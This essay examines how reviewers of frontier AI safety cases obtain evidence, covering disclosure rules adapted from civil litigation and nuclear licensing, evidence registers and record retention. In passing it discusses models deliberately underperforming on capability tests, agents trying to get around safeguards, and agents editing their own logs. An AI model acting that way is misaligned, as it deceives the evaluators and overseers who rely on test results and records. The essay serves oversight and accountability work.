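# Evidence, access and witnesses in the review of frontier AI safety cases

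## What a safety case is and why its reviewers lack information

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Operators in nuclear power, rail and aviation have written safety cases for decades. Since 2024, researchers and companies have been adapting the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The developer of a model writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to release the model to the public. A reviewer checks the case, and then someone with authority, perhaps the company's board or a government regulator, makes the decision.

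The reviewer has the awkward job here: judging an argument about a system that somebody else built, tested and documented.

### Claim, argument and evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The scope specifies which model the case covers, which safeguards it has, who has access to it and how long the case holds. The objective defines "safe enough". In the paper's example, the yearly chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. The argument explains why the evidence shows that the system meets the objective. The evidence consists of factual material such as test results, expert judgements and written procedures. A folder of test results or a list of the good practices a developer followed is not a safety case, because neither explains why the risk is acceptable.

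Engineers often shorten this to claim, argument and evidence. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, offer "the model cannot perform X harmful capability" as an example of a claim. A concrete version would be: this model cannot materially help a novice make a biological weapon. ("Materially" needs a baseline, normally what the same novice could manage without the model.)

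Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call the usual argument for such a claim an inability argument. The model is safe because it lacks the skill to do the harm, even with every restriction removed. Applied to the example, their version runs roughly like this:

1. A red team, meaning people whose job is to find ways to misuse the system, has worked out how a novice might use the model, for instance by asking a chatbot for a detailed recipe.
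2. The red team has designed harmless stand-in tests, or proxy tasks, such that a model that fails them could not give the dangerous help. One of their examples is scoring above 50% on a set of questions about bioweapon development.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after the developer has fine-tuned it (trained it further) on human demonstrations of how to do them.
4. That extra training would have brought out the ability if the model had it.
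5. The model will remain incapable for as long as it is in use, through updates and new tools.
6. The red team was about as good at finding dangerous uses as real attackers would be.

The capability tests are the evidence for step 3, but the other steps need different evidence. A reviewer needs training records to check step 4 and forecasts of later improvements to check step 5. To check step 6, the reviewer needs to know who was on the red team, how long they worked and what the developer let them try. A reviewer who receives only the test scores can check step 3 but has to take the other five steps on trust.

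Clymer and colleagues point out that a developer can easily show that a model has a dangerous capability by having it do the task, but showing that it lacks one is much harder. A better prompt might raise the score a great deal, and a sufficiently advanced model might deliberately underperform. This difference matters for disclosure. Suppose a developer tries forty prompting methods and the model passes with one of them. The thirty-nine failures are then very weak evidence that the model lacks the capability, and a safety case that reports only those failures is badly misleading even though every number in it is true. The one pass is adverse evidence, meaning evidence the developer holds that weakens its own safety case.

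AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, said in its 2024 plans for safety case research that a red team's failure to break a safeguard counts as evidence only if there is separate reason to think the team was capable and had good incentives to succeed. So a reviewer needs to know how people searched for flaws as well as what they found.

### From nuclear plants to AI training runs

Safety cases developed in the energy, petrochemical and transport industries. Regulators there had traditionally told companies which design rules to follow, but a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s raised doubts about whether companies that followed the rules were thinking about safety as a whole. Safety cases instead required companies to explain why their own systems were safe. In nuclear power, a regulator must approve the safety case before licensing a plant. Buhl and colleagues,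 who recount this history, acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though practitioners mostly believe they do.

Two papers from 2024 did much to bring the method to frontier AI. In March, Clymer and colleagues set out the kinds of argument a developer could make, and in October, Buhl and colleagues described the parts of a safety case and its possible uses in company policy and regulation. Developers have since moved from discussing safety cases to announcing them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those in aviation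 or nuclear power. By November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI listed safety cases among the new processes it had introduced and described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release.

The transfer from nuclear power is imperfect in a way that affects reviewers. Lee and colleagues observe that a classical safety case relies on a specification, so engineers know what each component should do and can check that it does it. Developers do not write a large AI model to such a specification; they discover what it can do after training it. An outside engineer can redo the calculations for a pressure vessel from its drawings. But an outside assessor can learn almost nothing from a description of a model's architecture about whether the model can help make a pathogen, and so needs the tests or the model itself.

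Capability tests are becoming a smaller part of the evidence. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely first on inability arguments and then, as models grew more powerful, on control arguments, which hold that the model could do harm but that monitoring and restrictions prevent it. OpenAI's 2026 guidelines fit that expectation, since they cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaved. An outside reviewer with access to a model can rerun a capability test, but not six months of monitoring or an internal investigation. For that evidence, the reviewer depends on what the developer recorded at the time and what its staff remember.

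### The information gap

The developer runs the tests, keeps the records, employs the witnesses and writes the argument. Any one of these would give it an advantage over a reviewer, and together they mean the reviewer may not know what to ask for.

The developer's better access to information and expertise is also one of the main reasons for using safety cases at all. Buhl and colleagues call this "information asymmetry" and count it among the conditions that favour safety cases over fixed rules. If the company understands its system far better than the regulator does, it makes sense to have the company work out how to show that the system is safe. But the same gap makes it hard for the regulator to tell a good answer from a bad one. Buhl and colleagues recognise this problem and say that a review body would ideally have model access and powers to gather information. They also warn that some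 of what developers know is tacit and hard to convey even where the law requires them to share it. A reviewer who can read every document may therefore still need to talk to the people who wrote them.

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report that draws on TechCrunch, OpenAI has proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. It favours setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI published its own models' scores, but they come from the company's internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. If thresholds rested on scores like these, a reviewer could not confirm that a safety case was due, let alone that it was sound.

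The developer also decides what to assess. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's process for assessing the gravest risks to covered models that it has deployed externally. For models in internal use, it applies the process only in some cases, for risks that arise from a model getting around oversight. There may be good reasons for this limit, but a reviewer who receives only the resulting assessments will not see what they leave out.

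Even when they act in good faith, people who have spent months building a system and then write the argument that it is safe tend to notice the evidence that agrees with them. Buhl and colleagues say a core lesson from other industries is that errors and confirmation bias can seriously distort safety cases when no capable body reviews them.

### Five kinds of reviewer

Reviewers may be the developer's own employees or assessors, meaning outside people or bodies that examine a developer's safety claims. An auditor is an assessor who gives a formal opinion on whether the developer has met stated criteria. In practice, reviewers differ most in whether they get information through the developer's consent or through compulsory power, which is legal authority to make someone produce records, allow inspection or testify, with a penalty for refusal. The best-known form is the subpoena, a legally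 enforceable order to testify or produce records.

| Reviewer | Who this is | Consent or compulsory power |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Employees who review a case that colleagues wrote | Consent: management grants access and can withdraw it |
| Contracted assessor | An outside testing group or consultancy that the developer engages | Consent: the contract sets what the assessor sees |
| Statutory auditor | An auditor whom the law obliges the developer to engage | Mixed: the law compels the audit, and the particular statute settles what the auditor can demand |
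| Regulator | A public body that enforces safety law | Compulsory power, within the limits of its statute |
| Court or legislature | A judge hearing a lawsuit, or a committee holding an inquiry | Compulsory power, including subpoenas |

Reviewers who know more about a company's evidence tend to have less power over the company. OpenAI's internal reviewers are its Safety Advisory Group and, above it, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The advisory group is far closer to the evidence than any court, but its members work within the organisation whose plans they may have to oppose. OpenAI also says only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. A court can order a company to produce a document, but only if somebody knows enough to describe it.

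Being part of government also doesn't determine which row a body belongs in. AISI is part of the British state, but it described its safety case work with two frontier developers in 2024 as research collaborations, so for a reviewer's purposes it worked with the developers' consent.

Courts have nevertheless begun to get involved. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Florida's attorney general asked a court for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until OpenAI had guardrails approved by a third party. Mowshowitz was unsure that the suit had merit. A judge who took up the request would be reviewing a kind of safety argument under rules not written for that purpose.

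Buhl and colleagues noted in 2024 that external evaluations tended to accompany model releases, but outsiders have had less chance to examine decisions made earlier, during training. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, says that outsiders typically step in only after something has gone wrong. That is too broad as a general description, though more accurate for decisions made during training. The proposal recommends placing independent examiners inside the companies.

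### How a review differs from a trial

Unlike a trial, the review of a safety case often lacks an opposing party with every reason to look for flaws, a judge with no stake in the result, and the power to summon witnesses.

The standard procedure, as Clymer and colleagues describe it, consists of a proposal and then an assessment, and nobody is assigned to argue against the proposal. They cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who warned that safety arguments often leave out important considerations and that evaluators may fail to notice. They also cite Charles Haddon-Cave, whose inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, in Afghanistan in 2006 led him to propose replacing safety cases with "risk cases" so that evaluators would concentrate on what could fail. Clymer and colleagues propose using both: outside experts would write a risk case against the system, the two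 sides would exchange several rounds of argument, and the evaluator would decide after reading both. They describe this as putting AI systems "on trial", and suggest that regulators fund the opposing experts so that at least as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case.

This would help with gaps in reasoning, which a clever outsider can spot by reading the safety case, but it would do much less about gaps in evidence. An opponent who sees only what the developer has released cannot argue from the fortieth test result in the earlier example, because they don't know it exists. In civil litigation, each side can usually demand documents from the other before trial, and much of the value of having an opponent comes from that.

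Companies can also use their own staff as opponents. According to thezvi's outline, OpenAI's guidelines call for written dissents called pre-mortems, in which staff assume that a project has failed and explain why. These employees can draw on evidence that no outsider has seen, but they depend on the company for their salaries.

Under the guidelines, the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist act as the judge by giving approval, and all of them work for the developer. A regulator with licensing powers would be more like a judge, though it might have to investigate as well as decide. Courts also have settled rules on which side must prove its case, while a review has to choose its own.

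Some of the witnesses a reviewer would want to question have left the developer. David Robinson used to lead the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its models. According to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, he left the company and then chose to write in The Atlantic that it was failing to take the care he believed was needed. Few people could tell a reviewer more about how those reports were put together, but a contracted assessor cannot require him to answer questions, and OpenAI can no longer send him to a meeting.

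A trial also examines past events, whereas the subject of a safety case keeps changing. The developer updates the model and users find new ways around its safeguards, so evidence that was complete may become incomplete within months. Clymer and colleagues therefore want auditors to keep checking after release, and regulators to revoke approval if the case no longer holds.

Anyone who designs a review, or has to judge whether one was done properly, is left with four questions:

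- What must the developer disclose, and by when? In the biological-weapons example, does that include the tests that the safety case does not cite?
- How does the reviewer get access to the model, the records and the staff?
- Who can make people speak, including those who have left the company or never worked there?
- What happens when disclosure is incomplete, both to the developer and to the decision that relied on it?

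## What a developer should disclose before the review begins

A reviewer can ask for a test result only if they know that somebody ran the test. If one prompting method in forty drew out a dangerous ability, nobody outside the company would think to ask about it. Advance disclosure avoids this problem because the developer hands over its evidence by a fixed date, before anyone has asked a question, and includes the evidence that the safety case leaves out.

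American law has two long-established versions of the duty to disclose evidence, one for civil lawsuits and one for nuclear licensing. They differ on whether a party must volunteer evidence against itself, the kind of evidence that a reviewer of an AI safety case most needs.

### The contents of the package

The package should open with an exact description of the model version, the instructions and tools it runs with, the safeguards around it, and who will have access. The exact version matters because developers keep training models while they test them. If the evaluation team tested a version from early March and the company plans to release one from mid-April, every result in the package concerns a different model from the one to be released. The difference may not matter, but the developer should list what changed between the versions and which tests it repeated, so that the assessor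 can judge.

The developer should also disclose every test that bears on the claim, including tests with unwelcome results, tests that broke and tests it stopped halfway. The developer decides which tests count as broken, and people look harder for faults in a test when they dislike the result, so broken tests should be disclosed even when the fault, such as a crash in the grading software, makes the scores meaningless. Abandoned tests raise the same problem. Suppose a developer recruits twenty novices to see how far the model helps them, then stops after six because the trial is over budget. If four of the six were making good progress, the assessor will want to know that, and may want to check the budget to confirm why the trial stopped.

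A test score means little unless the developer also discloses the method and effort behind it. For each test, the developer should report how many attempts the model got at each question, whether the model could use tools, and how much extra training it received to bring out hidden ability. The developer should also report how many hours the red team spent and what its members knew about biology. Finally, it should give the score at which it would have called the model dangerous and the date on which it chose that score, because a danger threshold of 50% offers little assurance if somebody picked it after seeing a result of 47%.

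The developer should also set out, in a separate statement, the evidence it thinks counts against its own case. An assessor could in principle find the same facts in the test files, but the statement saves time and makes it harder for the developer to claim later that it overlooked something.

The developer should also disclose internal dissent, such as OpenAI's pre-mortems. An assessor needs both the dissent and management's answer to it, because a serious objection with a good answer is often reassuring. However, employees who expect outsiders to read their objections may phrase them more carefully or stop writing them down. The developer can reduce this effect by identifying authors by role, or by letting assessors read the documents on its premises, but employees will probably still be less candid.

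The package should give the names and roles of the people who ran the important tests, saw the raw results or objected to the conclusions. It should include contractors and people who have left, because someone who has left may be the only person who remembers why the company stopped a particular test. The developer may not be able to produce a former employee for interview, but it can tell the assessor who they are and what they worked on.

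Finally, the assessor needs a list of what the developer is withholding. Each entry should give enough detail for somebody to challenge it: the date, the author's role, the subject, the reason for withholding the item, and who may see it instead. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies' redactions hid nothing further that was important to METR's conclusions. An assessor can honestly say this only if it knows what was redacted, so it has to learn what is missing well before the public does.

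### What selective reporting does to the evidence

The case for disclosing every test is that a developer could otherwise report only the reassuring results. If a model is dangerous and each of five independent test set-ups has a 40% chance of making it look safe, the chance that all five show the danger is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. At least one set-up therefore gives a reassuring result about 92% of the time, while all five do so only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵).

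A developer that can choose which test result to submit will nearly always have a reassuring one, even when the model is dangerous. It doesn't have to falsify anything or run a bad test.

How much each kind of report should change an assessor's view also depends on how a safe model performs. Suppose that a safe model looks safe in each set-up 95% of the time (a grader's mistake can make it look dangerous), and that the assessor initially considers danger and safety equally likely.

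| What the assessor learns | Chance of this if the model is dangerous | Chance of this if the model is safe | Probability of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the five set-ups reassured | 92% | Over 99.9% | 48% |
| All five reassured | 1% | 77% | 1% |
| Exactly four reassured | 8% | 20% | 27% |
| Exactly three reassured | 23% | 2% | 91% |

Because the assessor starts at 50%, the probability of danger in the last column is the dangerous-model figure divided by the sum of the dangerous-model and safe-model figures. One hand-picked result lowers that probability only to 48%, so it is barely useful. An assessor who wrongly believes that this result came from the only test will put the probability at 30%, which is much too low. Three reassuring results out of five are strong evidence of danger on these assumptions, even though they are a majority.

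Even if a rule requires the developer to report "all five" tests, the developer could run ten set-ups and present the best five as the whole set. A dangerous model will give at least five reassuring results out of ten about 37% of the time, but five out of five only 1% of the time. The rule works only if the developer commits to the list of tests before seeing the results.

The other weak point is the assumption that the tests are independent. If all five set-ups use the same poor prompting method, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and in the extreme case a dangerous model will pass all five 40% of the time. A model that deliberately underperforms could also pass all five. The developer should therefore disclose what its tests have in common, such as questions, prompts, graders and staff.

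A developer that must report every test can also keep its record clean by running fewer tests. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, a machine-written summary of a 2025 METR post on what companies should share, reports that METR acknowledged disclosure could give developers an incentive not to discover risks. A competent assessor should partly offset this incentive by giving a developer little credit for testing once. One reassuring result from one test leaves the calculated probability of danger at 30%, while five out of five brings it down to 1%.

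That helps only if the assessor can reject what the developer provides. A firmer remedy is a required minimum set of tests, chosen in advance by someone other than the developer. The developer must then run even the tests that might produce unwelcome results, and report each result or explain why there is none. This removes the easiest way to stay ignorant of a danger, which is not to test for it. However, a minimum set won't catch a danger that nobody thought to include, and a developer could still choose to run no other tests.

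### The evidence register

An evidence register is a dated list of every relevant test, record and knowledgeable person, including those that the safety case does not cite. The developer opens an entry when it plans a test, before it knows the result, and keeps the entry if it later cancels the test. Part of a register for the biological-weapons example might look like this:

| Entry | Opened | Test, record or person | Position now | Cited in the safety case? |
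|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-07 | 3 March | Bioweapon questions, ordinary prompting | Finished: below the danger threshold | Yes |
| T-08 | 3 March | Same questions after extra training | Finished: above the threshold in one run of four | No |
| T-11 | 10 March | Trial with twenty novices | Stopped after six; stated reason: budget | No |
| D-02 | 24 March | Memo disputing the grading of T-08 | Withheld from the package; assessor may read it on site | No |
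| P-05 | 24 March | Contractor who graded T-08 and T-11 | Left in April; contact details on file | No |

The safety case cites only T-07. With the register in hand, an assessor would ask about T-08 within a few minutes, then read the memo and try to speak to the contractor. None of this requires the developer to agree that T-08 is important. (Whether anyone altered the register afterwards is a separate problem, which depends on how the developer keeps its records.)

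A register also helps with the complaint that full disclosure will bury assessors in documents. Some developers might even do this on purpose, since a bad result is hard to find among a hundred thousand files. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, had a similar problem in its hearings, where its staff had to compile a "hearing file" on the disputed application. The NRC argued in the Federal Register (2026) that the file was burdensome and of little value because it covered the entire application instead of just the contested points.

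For a safety case, the remedy is to index the submission by the steps of the argument. For example, if one step addresses whether extra training would have brought out a hidden ability, all the evidence on that question goes under it, whether or not it supports the developer's case. The developer can deliver the main documents at once and describe bulky material, such as raw transcripts, by category and location, provided the assessor has a right to copies on request. Both American rules allow such descriptions.

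### Rule 26: disclosure in civil lawsuits

In American federal courts, Rule 26 of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* governs discovery, the stage before trial when the two sides collect evidence from each other. Each side must first disclose certain information "without awaiting a discovery request". It must name people likely to have relevant information, say what they know about, and supply its documents or describe them by category and location. The usual deadline is 14 days after the parties meet to plan discovery.

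OpenJurist's *28 USC Appendix Rule 26* requires a party to disclose what is reasonably available to it at the time, even if its own investigation is unfinished or the other side has disclosed inadequately or not at all. A safety case review needs the same provision because an AI developer will always have another test running.

But the initial duty covers only the people and documents that a party "may use to support its claims or defenses". Under this part of the rule, a company does not have to disclose a memo that would defeat its case. A developer following the same wording could disclose only T-07 from the register above.

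The narrow initial disclosure under Rule 26 works in civil litigation because the other side can then demand documents, send written questions and examine witnesses under oath. A contracted AI assessor can only ask for more evidence. Copying only the first step of Rule 26 would therefore let the developer submit the evidence it likes through a procedure that looks formal.

The rule requires more disclosure about experts. An expert whom a party hires to testify must normally write and sign a report with all of their opinions, the reasons for them, and the facts or data they considered, including any they did not rely on. According to Justia's *Rule 26*, the report must also list the expert's publications from the past ten years, the cases in which they testified during the past four, and their pay for the work. For experts who do not have to write a report, the party must still disclose the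 subject of their evidence and summarise the facts and opinions they will give.

This part would transfer well. The person who led each major test could sign a report covering all the data they considered, and a contracted red team could disclose its fee and its earlier work for the same company. Payment doesn't make a result wrong, but it can affect how much reason the testers had to look hard for problems, which an assessor needs to know when they found none.

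Rule 26 also requires a party to correct its disclosure in good time if it learns that the disclosure was materially incomplete or incorrect, unless the other side has already learned of the correction during discovery or in writing. For hired experts, the duty covers both the written report and the answers they gave under questioning before trial. The NRC has a matching provision for its more formal hearings (FindLaw, *Discovery—required disclosures*). An AI review that uses interviews should include the same duty. If an engineer tells an assessor in May that nobody has broken a safeguard, and somebody breaks it in June, the developer should correct the interview answer as well as the safety case.

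### The nuclear rules: disclosure in licensing

Members of the public can contest particular points in an application for a nuclear licence, which the NRC calls contentions, before a presiding officer or a licensing board. Most of these hearings follow the disclosure rule in 10 CFR 2.336 (eCFR, *General discovery*). As of July 2026, the rule required each party other than NRC staff to disclose all documents and data relevant to the contentions that were in its possession, custody or control, within 30 days of the grant of a hearing and without waiting for a request.

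Applicants must disclose relevant documents even when those documents hurt their case. For example, an applicant that has an unfavourable engineering analysis of a contested valve must disclose it even if it does not plan to mention it at the hearing. NRC staff have a parallel duty, which expressly covers documents both for and against the application. Under the same standard, a developer would have to disclose T-08 when its biological-weapons claim is reviewed.

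The NRC's rule has to require broad disclosure because these disclosures are normally the only discovery that the parties get. Initial disclosures under Rule 26 can be narrower because the parties can request more afterwards. In an AI review, a modest first package may be enough if the assessors will have a firm right to demand more later, but broad initial disclosure is much safer if they will depend on the developer's consent.

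Each party must also list the relevant documents it is withholding as privileged or protected, with enough information for others to assess that claim. A named person must swear an affidavit that the disclosures are accurate and complete as of that date. When a company simply publishes a report, there may be nobody who has stated that nothing is missing.

A party must identify the people whose opinions it relies on and may call as witnesses, but it need not name an engineer who disagreed and moved to another job. The initial disclosures under Rule 26 leave a similar gap. An evidence register that lists everyone with important knowledge therefore goes further than either rule.

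The NRC has since cut the duty back. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that, for proceedings the NRC announces from 3 December, a final rule of 3 November 2026 removes the staff's hearing file and excludes non-public drafts and certain internal communications from disclosure. The NRC said in its March proposal that parties already commonly agreed to leave out such drafts.

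Reviewers of AI safety cases should be more hesitant than reactor reviewers to leave drafts out of disclosure. Omitting them may be sensible in a reactor case, because a finished engineering analysis can usually stand on its own. In AI development, abandoned tests, early readings of a result and objections from staff often survive only in drafts and internal messages. It would be better to exclude duplicates and routine edits but keep any draft whose conclusion about safety differs from the final version's.

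A second nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.9, applies whether or not anyone contests the licence. Under NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), the information an applicant or licensee gives the NRC, and the records the law requires it to keep, must be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The rule covers true statements that mislead by omission. Reporting only thirty-nine of forty prompting methods would mislead in the same way. The NRC's newer Part 53 includes a section with the same title, eCFR's *Completeness and accuracy of information*.

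Rule 50.9 also requires a company to notify the NRC within two working days of identifying information with a significant implication for public health and safety, unless another reporting rule already covers it. A company breaches this requirement only if it fails to report information that it has itself identified as significant, so a company that never decides whether a finding is significant doesn't breach it. That company might still breach the general duty of completeness if it gives the NRC a misleading account.

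AI reviewers can tie disclosure deadlines to specific events. For example, requiring developers to notify reviewers within two working days if any test crosses its danger threshold leaves less room for a committee to delay while it debates whether a result is "significant".

### When to disclose, and what to do about later news

A disclosure package needs a cut-off date, the last day whose results it must include. Without one, neither the developer nor the assessor can tell whether the package is complete. METR stated a window for its pilot assessment, from 16 February to 16 March 2026, so a reader will not mistake the absence of an April incident for an omission.

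The cut-off should fall shortly before delivery, because people need a few days to collect and check the material. Similarly, under NRC practice, documents that a party created, obtained or found in the two weeks before a regular update is due can wait until the next update.

Assessors need a day to read a register but could need months to repeat a trial with human novices. Under Rule 26, expert reports are normally due at least 90 days before trial, which gives the other side time to find its own expert and reply. The NRC's March proposal would have cut the time for preparing initial disclosures to 20 days from the order admitting contentions. That is probably enough time for a well-organised developer to assemble a package if it has kept a register all along, but it isn't enough for an outsider to check six steps of an argument about a system they have never used.

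The safest course is to fix the reading time and let the decision date move. If assessors get 45 days and the package arrives on 8 June, a decision can come on 23 July. If the package arrives two weeks late, the decision can come two weeks later. If the release date is fixed instead, every delay by the developer shortens the assessors' reading time.

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that companies should at least test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, since thieves could steal a model, staff could misuse it, or the model itself could act against its developer's wishes. This argument supports counting the disclosure deadline back from widespread internal use rather than from public release, which was the natural choice for years. The developer would submit a first package before the model goes to most of its staff,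 and another before release if the system has changed.

The duty to supplement applies after delivery. Parties in NRC hearings update their disclosures monthly. They did so every 14 days until the NRC relaxed the interval, as it explained in the Federal Register (2012). In March 2026, the NRC proposed that parties stop the regular updates during the hearing, when everyone is busiest, though they would still have to report relevant new developments.

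An AI developer may change the model, its tools and its safeguards within a month, so monthly updates alone make less sense than they do for a reactor design that changes slowly. A result above a danger threshold, a broken safeguard, an incident, or an error in something the safety case relies on should reach the assessors within two working days. Everything else can go into a monthly update to the register.

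The assessors then need time to respond. In most proceedings, the NRC's March proposal would have given people 30 days to raise a new contention after new, materially different information appeared. An AI review could set a similar period for serious news. If a red team breaks the main safeguard on 10 July, a decision on 23 July would leave thirteen days to examine the failure and test the repair, which is probably too few.

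The duty should also last longer in AI practice than in nuclear practice. In an NRC hearing, it normally ends when the presiding officer decides the contention, because the dispute is over. A safety case remains in use for as long as people rely on it, so the developer should keep supplementing it until withdrawing the system or replacing the case.

### How the AI proposals compare

Proposals for AI have concentrated on what developers should explain. STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard that began with chemical and biological tests, covers which threat a test represents, how its designers built and scored it, how testers drew out the model's abilities, how humans performed, and what the developer concluded. That is roughly the account of method and effort that a disclosure package needs. It resembles an expert's report under Rule 26, though STREAM is a standard for what developers publish and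 no court enforces it. An assessor also can't learn from good reports of individual tests how many tests there were, so STREAM works best alongside a register.

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organisations, sets minimum expectations for independence, access and transparency when outsiders assess a system. These conditions affect what an assessor can do with a package after it arrives. An assessor with excellent access to a model can run new tests, but access to the model alone won't reveal that the company abandoned a novice trial in March.

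According to METR's *Featured Research*, its 2025 post *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* consists of areas for transparency and technical questions that a developer could answer. Questions have an advantage over the legal rules because they can bring out information that nobody has written down. But a company writes its answers with the reader in mind, so a memo an engineer wrote to a colleague in March is usually better evidence of what the company believed in March. A review should ask for both written answers and documents from the time.

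OpenAI's September 2026 proposal on safety cases for AI training is the most demanding about timing. It calls for documentation before a training run continues, so the first disclosure would come earlier than in a review tied to release. But documentation that explains why a run is safe is itself a kind of safety case. If assessors receive only that, they get the developer's argument without the evidence it leaves out. Combining OpenAI's trigger with the NRC's relevance test and sworn certificate would create a much stronger duty than any of them does alone.

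### Hazardous details and trade secrets

Some evidence is dangerous to share. The proxy questions for a bioweapons test might help someone build a weapon, and the model's best answers certainly could. A full account of how a red team broke a safeguard would show others how to break it. Companies also have commercial secrets to protect, and will worry that an assessor may later work for a competitor. The LessWrong essay accepts that security sometimes has to take priority over transparency.

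The usual reply is tiered disclosure, in which different readers see different amounts. According to PulseAugur, METR's options included sharing material with government bodies or outside researchers, or going through trusted intermediaries. The NRC's disclosure rule has a working procedure for the most sensitive tier. It covers Safeguards Information, a protected category of information under the Atomic Energy Act. A participant in a hearing who wants to see it generally has to get through several checks:

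1. The presiding officer must find that the person needs the information for the hearing.
2. The person gives fingerprints for an FBI criminal records check.
3. The NRC's Office of Administration investigates their background and decides whether they are trustworthy and reliable.
4. Before a final refusal, the person can see the records behind it and contest mistakes. After a refusal, they have 15 days to seek review by another officer.
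5. The presiding officer can attach conditions, such as a sworn promise not to disclose the information.

An applicant for a licence can argue that a document is sensitive, but public officials decide who may read it. In a voluntary AI review, the developer often has to classify its own documents, and it will be tempted to label its most embarrassing results as the most hazardous. An independent person with the right clearance could check a sample of those decisions.

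For the biological-weapons claim, the developer could send the exact questions and answers only to two or three cleared biologists. All the assessors would get the scores, methods, testing effort and full register. The public might get the number of tests, the main results and a short account of what the developer withheld.

Trade secrets need a lighter version of the same arrangement. An assessor can check that a developer has reported all its tests without knowing how the developer put together its training data. If a secret is relevant to the claim, such as a training method that might hide an ability from the tests, an assessor with no ties to a competitor can read it under a confidentiality agreement.

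These limits apply to the contents of evidence and seldom to its existence. An attacker would learn very little from an entry such as "T-08: bioweapon questions after extra training, above the danger threshold in one run of four". A developer that wants to withhold an entry should have to persuade an independent person that the bare description is dangerous. If only an intermediary has read the underlying material, the register should record that, so that the other assessors know which parts of the case they are taking on that person's word.

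## Keeping the records and showing that they are complete

If the evidence register shows that a test took place in March, an assessor will want the transcripts, but by July the developer may no longer have them. Often the storage system has deleted them automatically, for example because an engineer set a 90-day limit two years earlier. The assessor can't easily tell this from deliberate destruction. A review therefore needs rules on what to keep and a way to check that the files the developer hands over are the originals.

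### What to keep, and how it disappears

T-08 in the example register is the set of bioweapon questions that the model answered after extra training. An assessor would need six kinds of record to check the result.

| Record | Why the assessor needs it | How it usually disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | To confirm that the test concerns the model up for release | Engineers overwrite old snapshots to free storage |
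| Test configuration: prompts, tools, number of attempts, grading software | To rerun the test | Somebody edits the settings file for the next test |
| Full transcripts | To check the grading | A deletion schedule removes them and leaves only the scores |
| Agent logs: commands, files and messages | To reconstruct what the model did | Several systems each hold part of the log and delete it at different times |
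| Reasoning traces, the text a model produces while working towards an answer | To look for signs that it was underperforming on purpose | The software saves only a summary, or nothing |
| Decision memos | To see what managers knew, and when | Chat messages expire, and new drafts replace old ones |

Agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with software tools, leave the messiest records. Fortuna (2026) writes in *When the AI lies to its own logs* that companies' incident plans rarely define what to preserve from an agent's memory, the material it retrieved or its chain of calls to other software. When an agent's working text grows too long for the model, the software may also replace the older part with a summary, a step engineers call context compaction. If the agent spent an hour trying to get around a safeguard and the summary reads "resolved permissions issue", the assessor loses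 the most important part of the run unless another system kept the full text.

*Open resources for investigating AI incidents*, a practitioners' guide from AI Investigations, advises investigators to ask what compaction destroyed and whether the agent could write to its own record. A log that the agent could edit is poor evidence of what it did. The guide also warns against treating an agent's statements about itself as testimony.

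Someone has to settle all this long before a review. ComplexDiscovery, a publication on electronic evidence, points out that retention policies determine years in advance which questions a record can be used to answer. In *Investigation of large language models, GenAI, and proprietary AI systems*, Scanlon (2026) calls this kind of preparation "forensic readiness" and wants regulators to ensure that investigators can examine AI systems.

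Cost is a weak excuse for losing transcripts. Ten thousand transcripts of 50,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) come to about two gigabytes of text, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Model snapshots take up far more space. One snapshot of a trillion-parameter model is about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a training run can produce hundreds. A sensible rule would require developers to keep every snapshot they tested for the safety case and let them delete most of the rest. Privacy is a better reason for deletion, because monitoring logs from a released product contain real people's conversations. Developers may need to keep those logs for less time or remove names from them.

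### Laws that require reports but not records

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require frontier developers to report certain safety incidents to the state. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026), a Lawfare article, argues that these laws do not specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep. This gap is serious because the developer writes the report, and an official who doubts it needs the underlying logs to check it. LaRoche notes that the Illinois law also requires an annual independent audit, but an auditor who arrives eleven months after a test can examine only what the developer still has.

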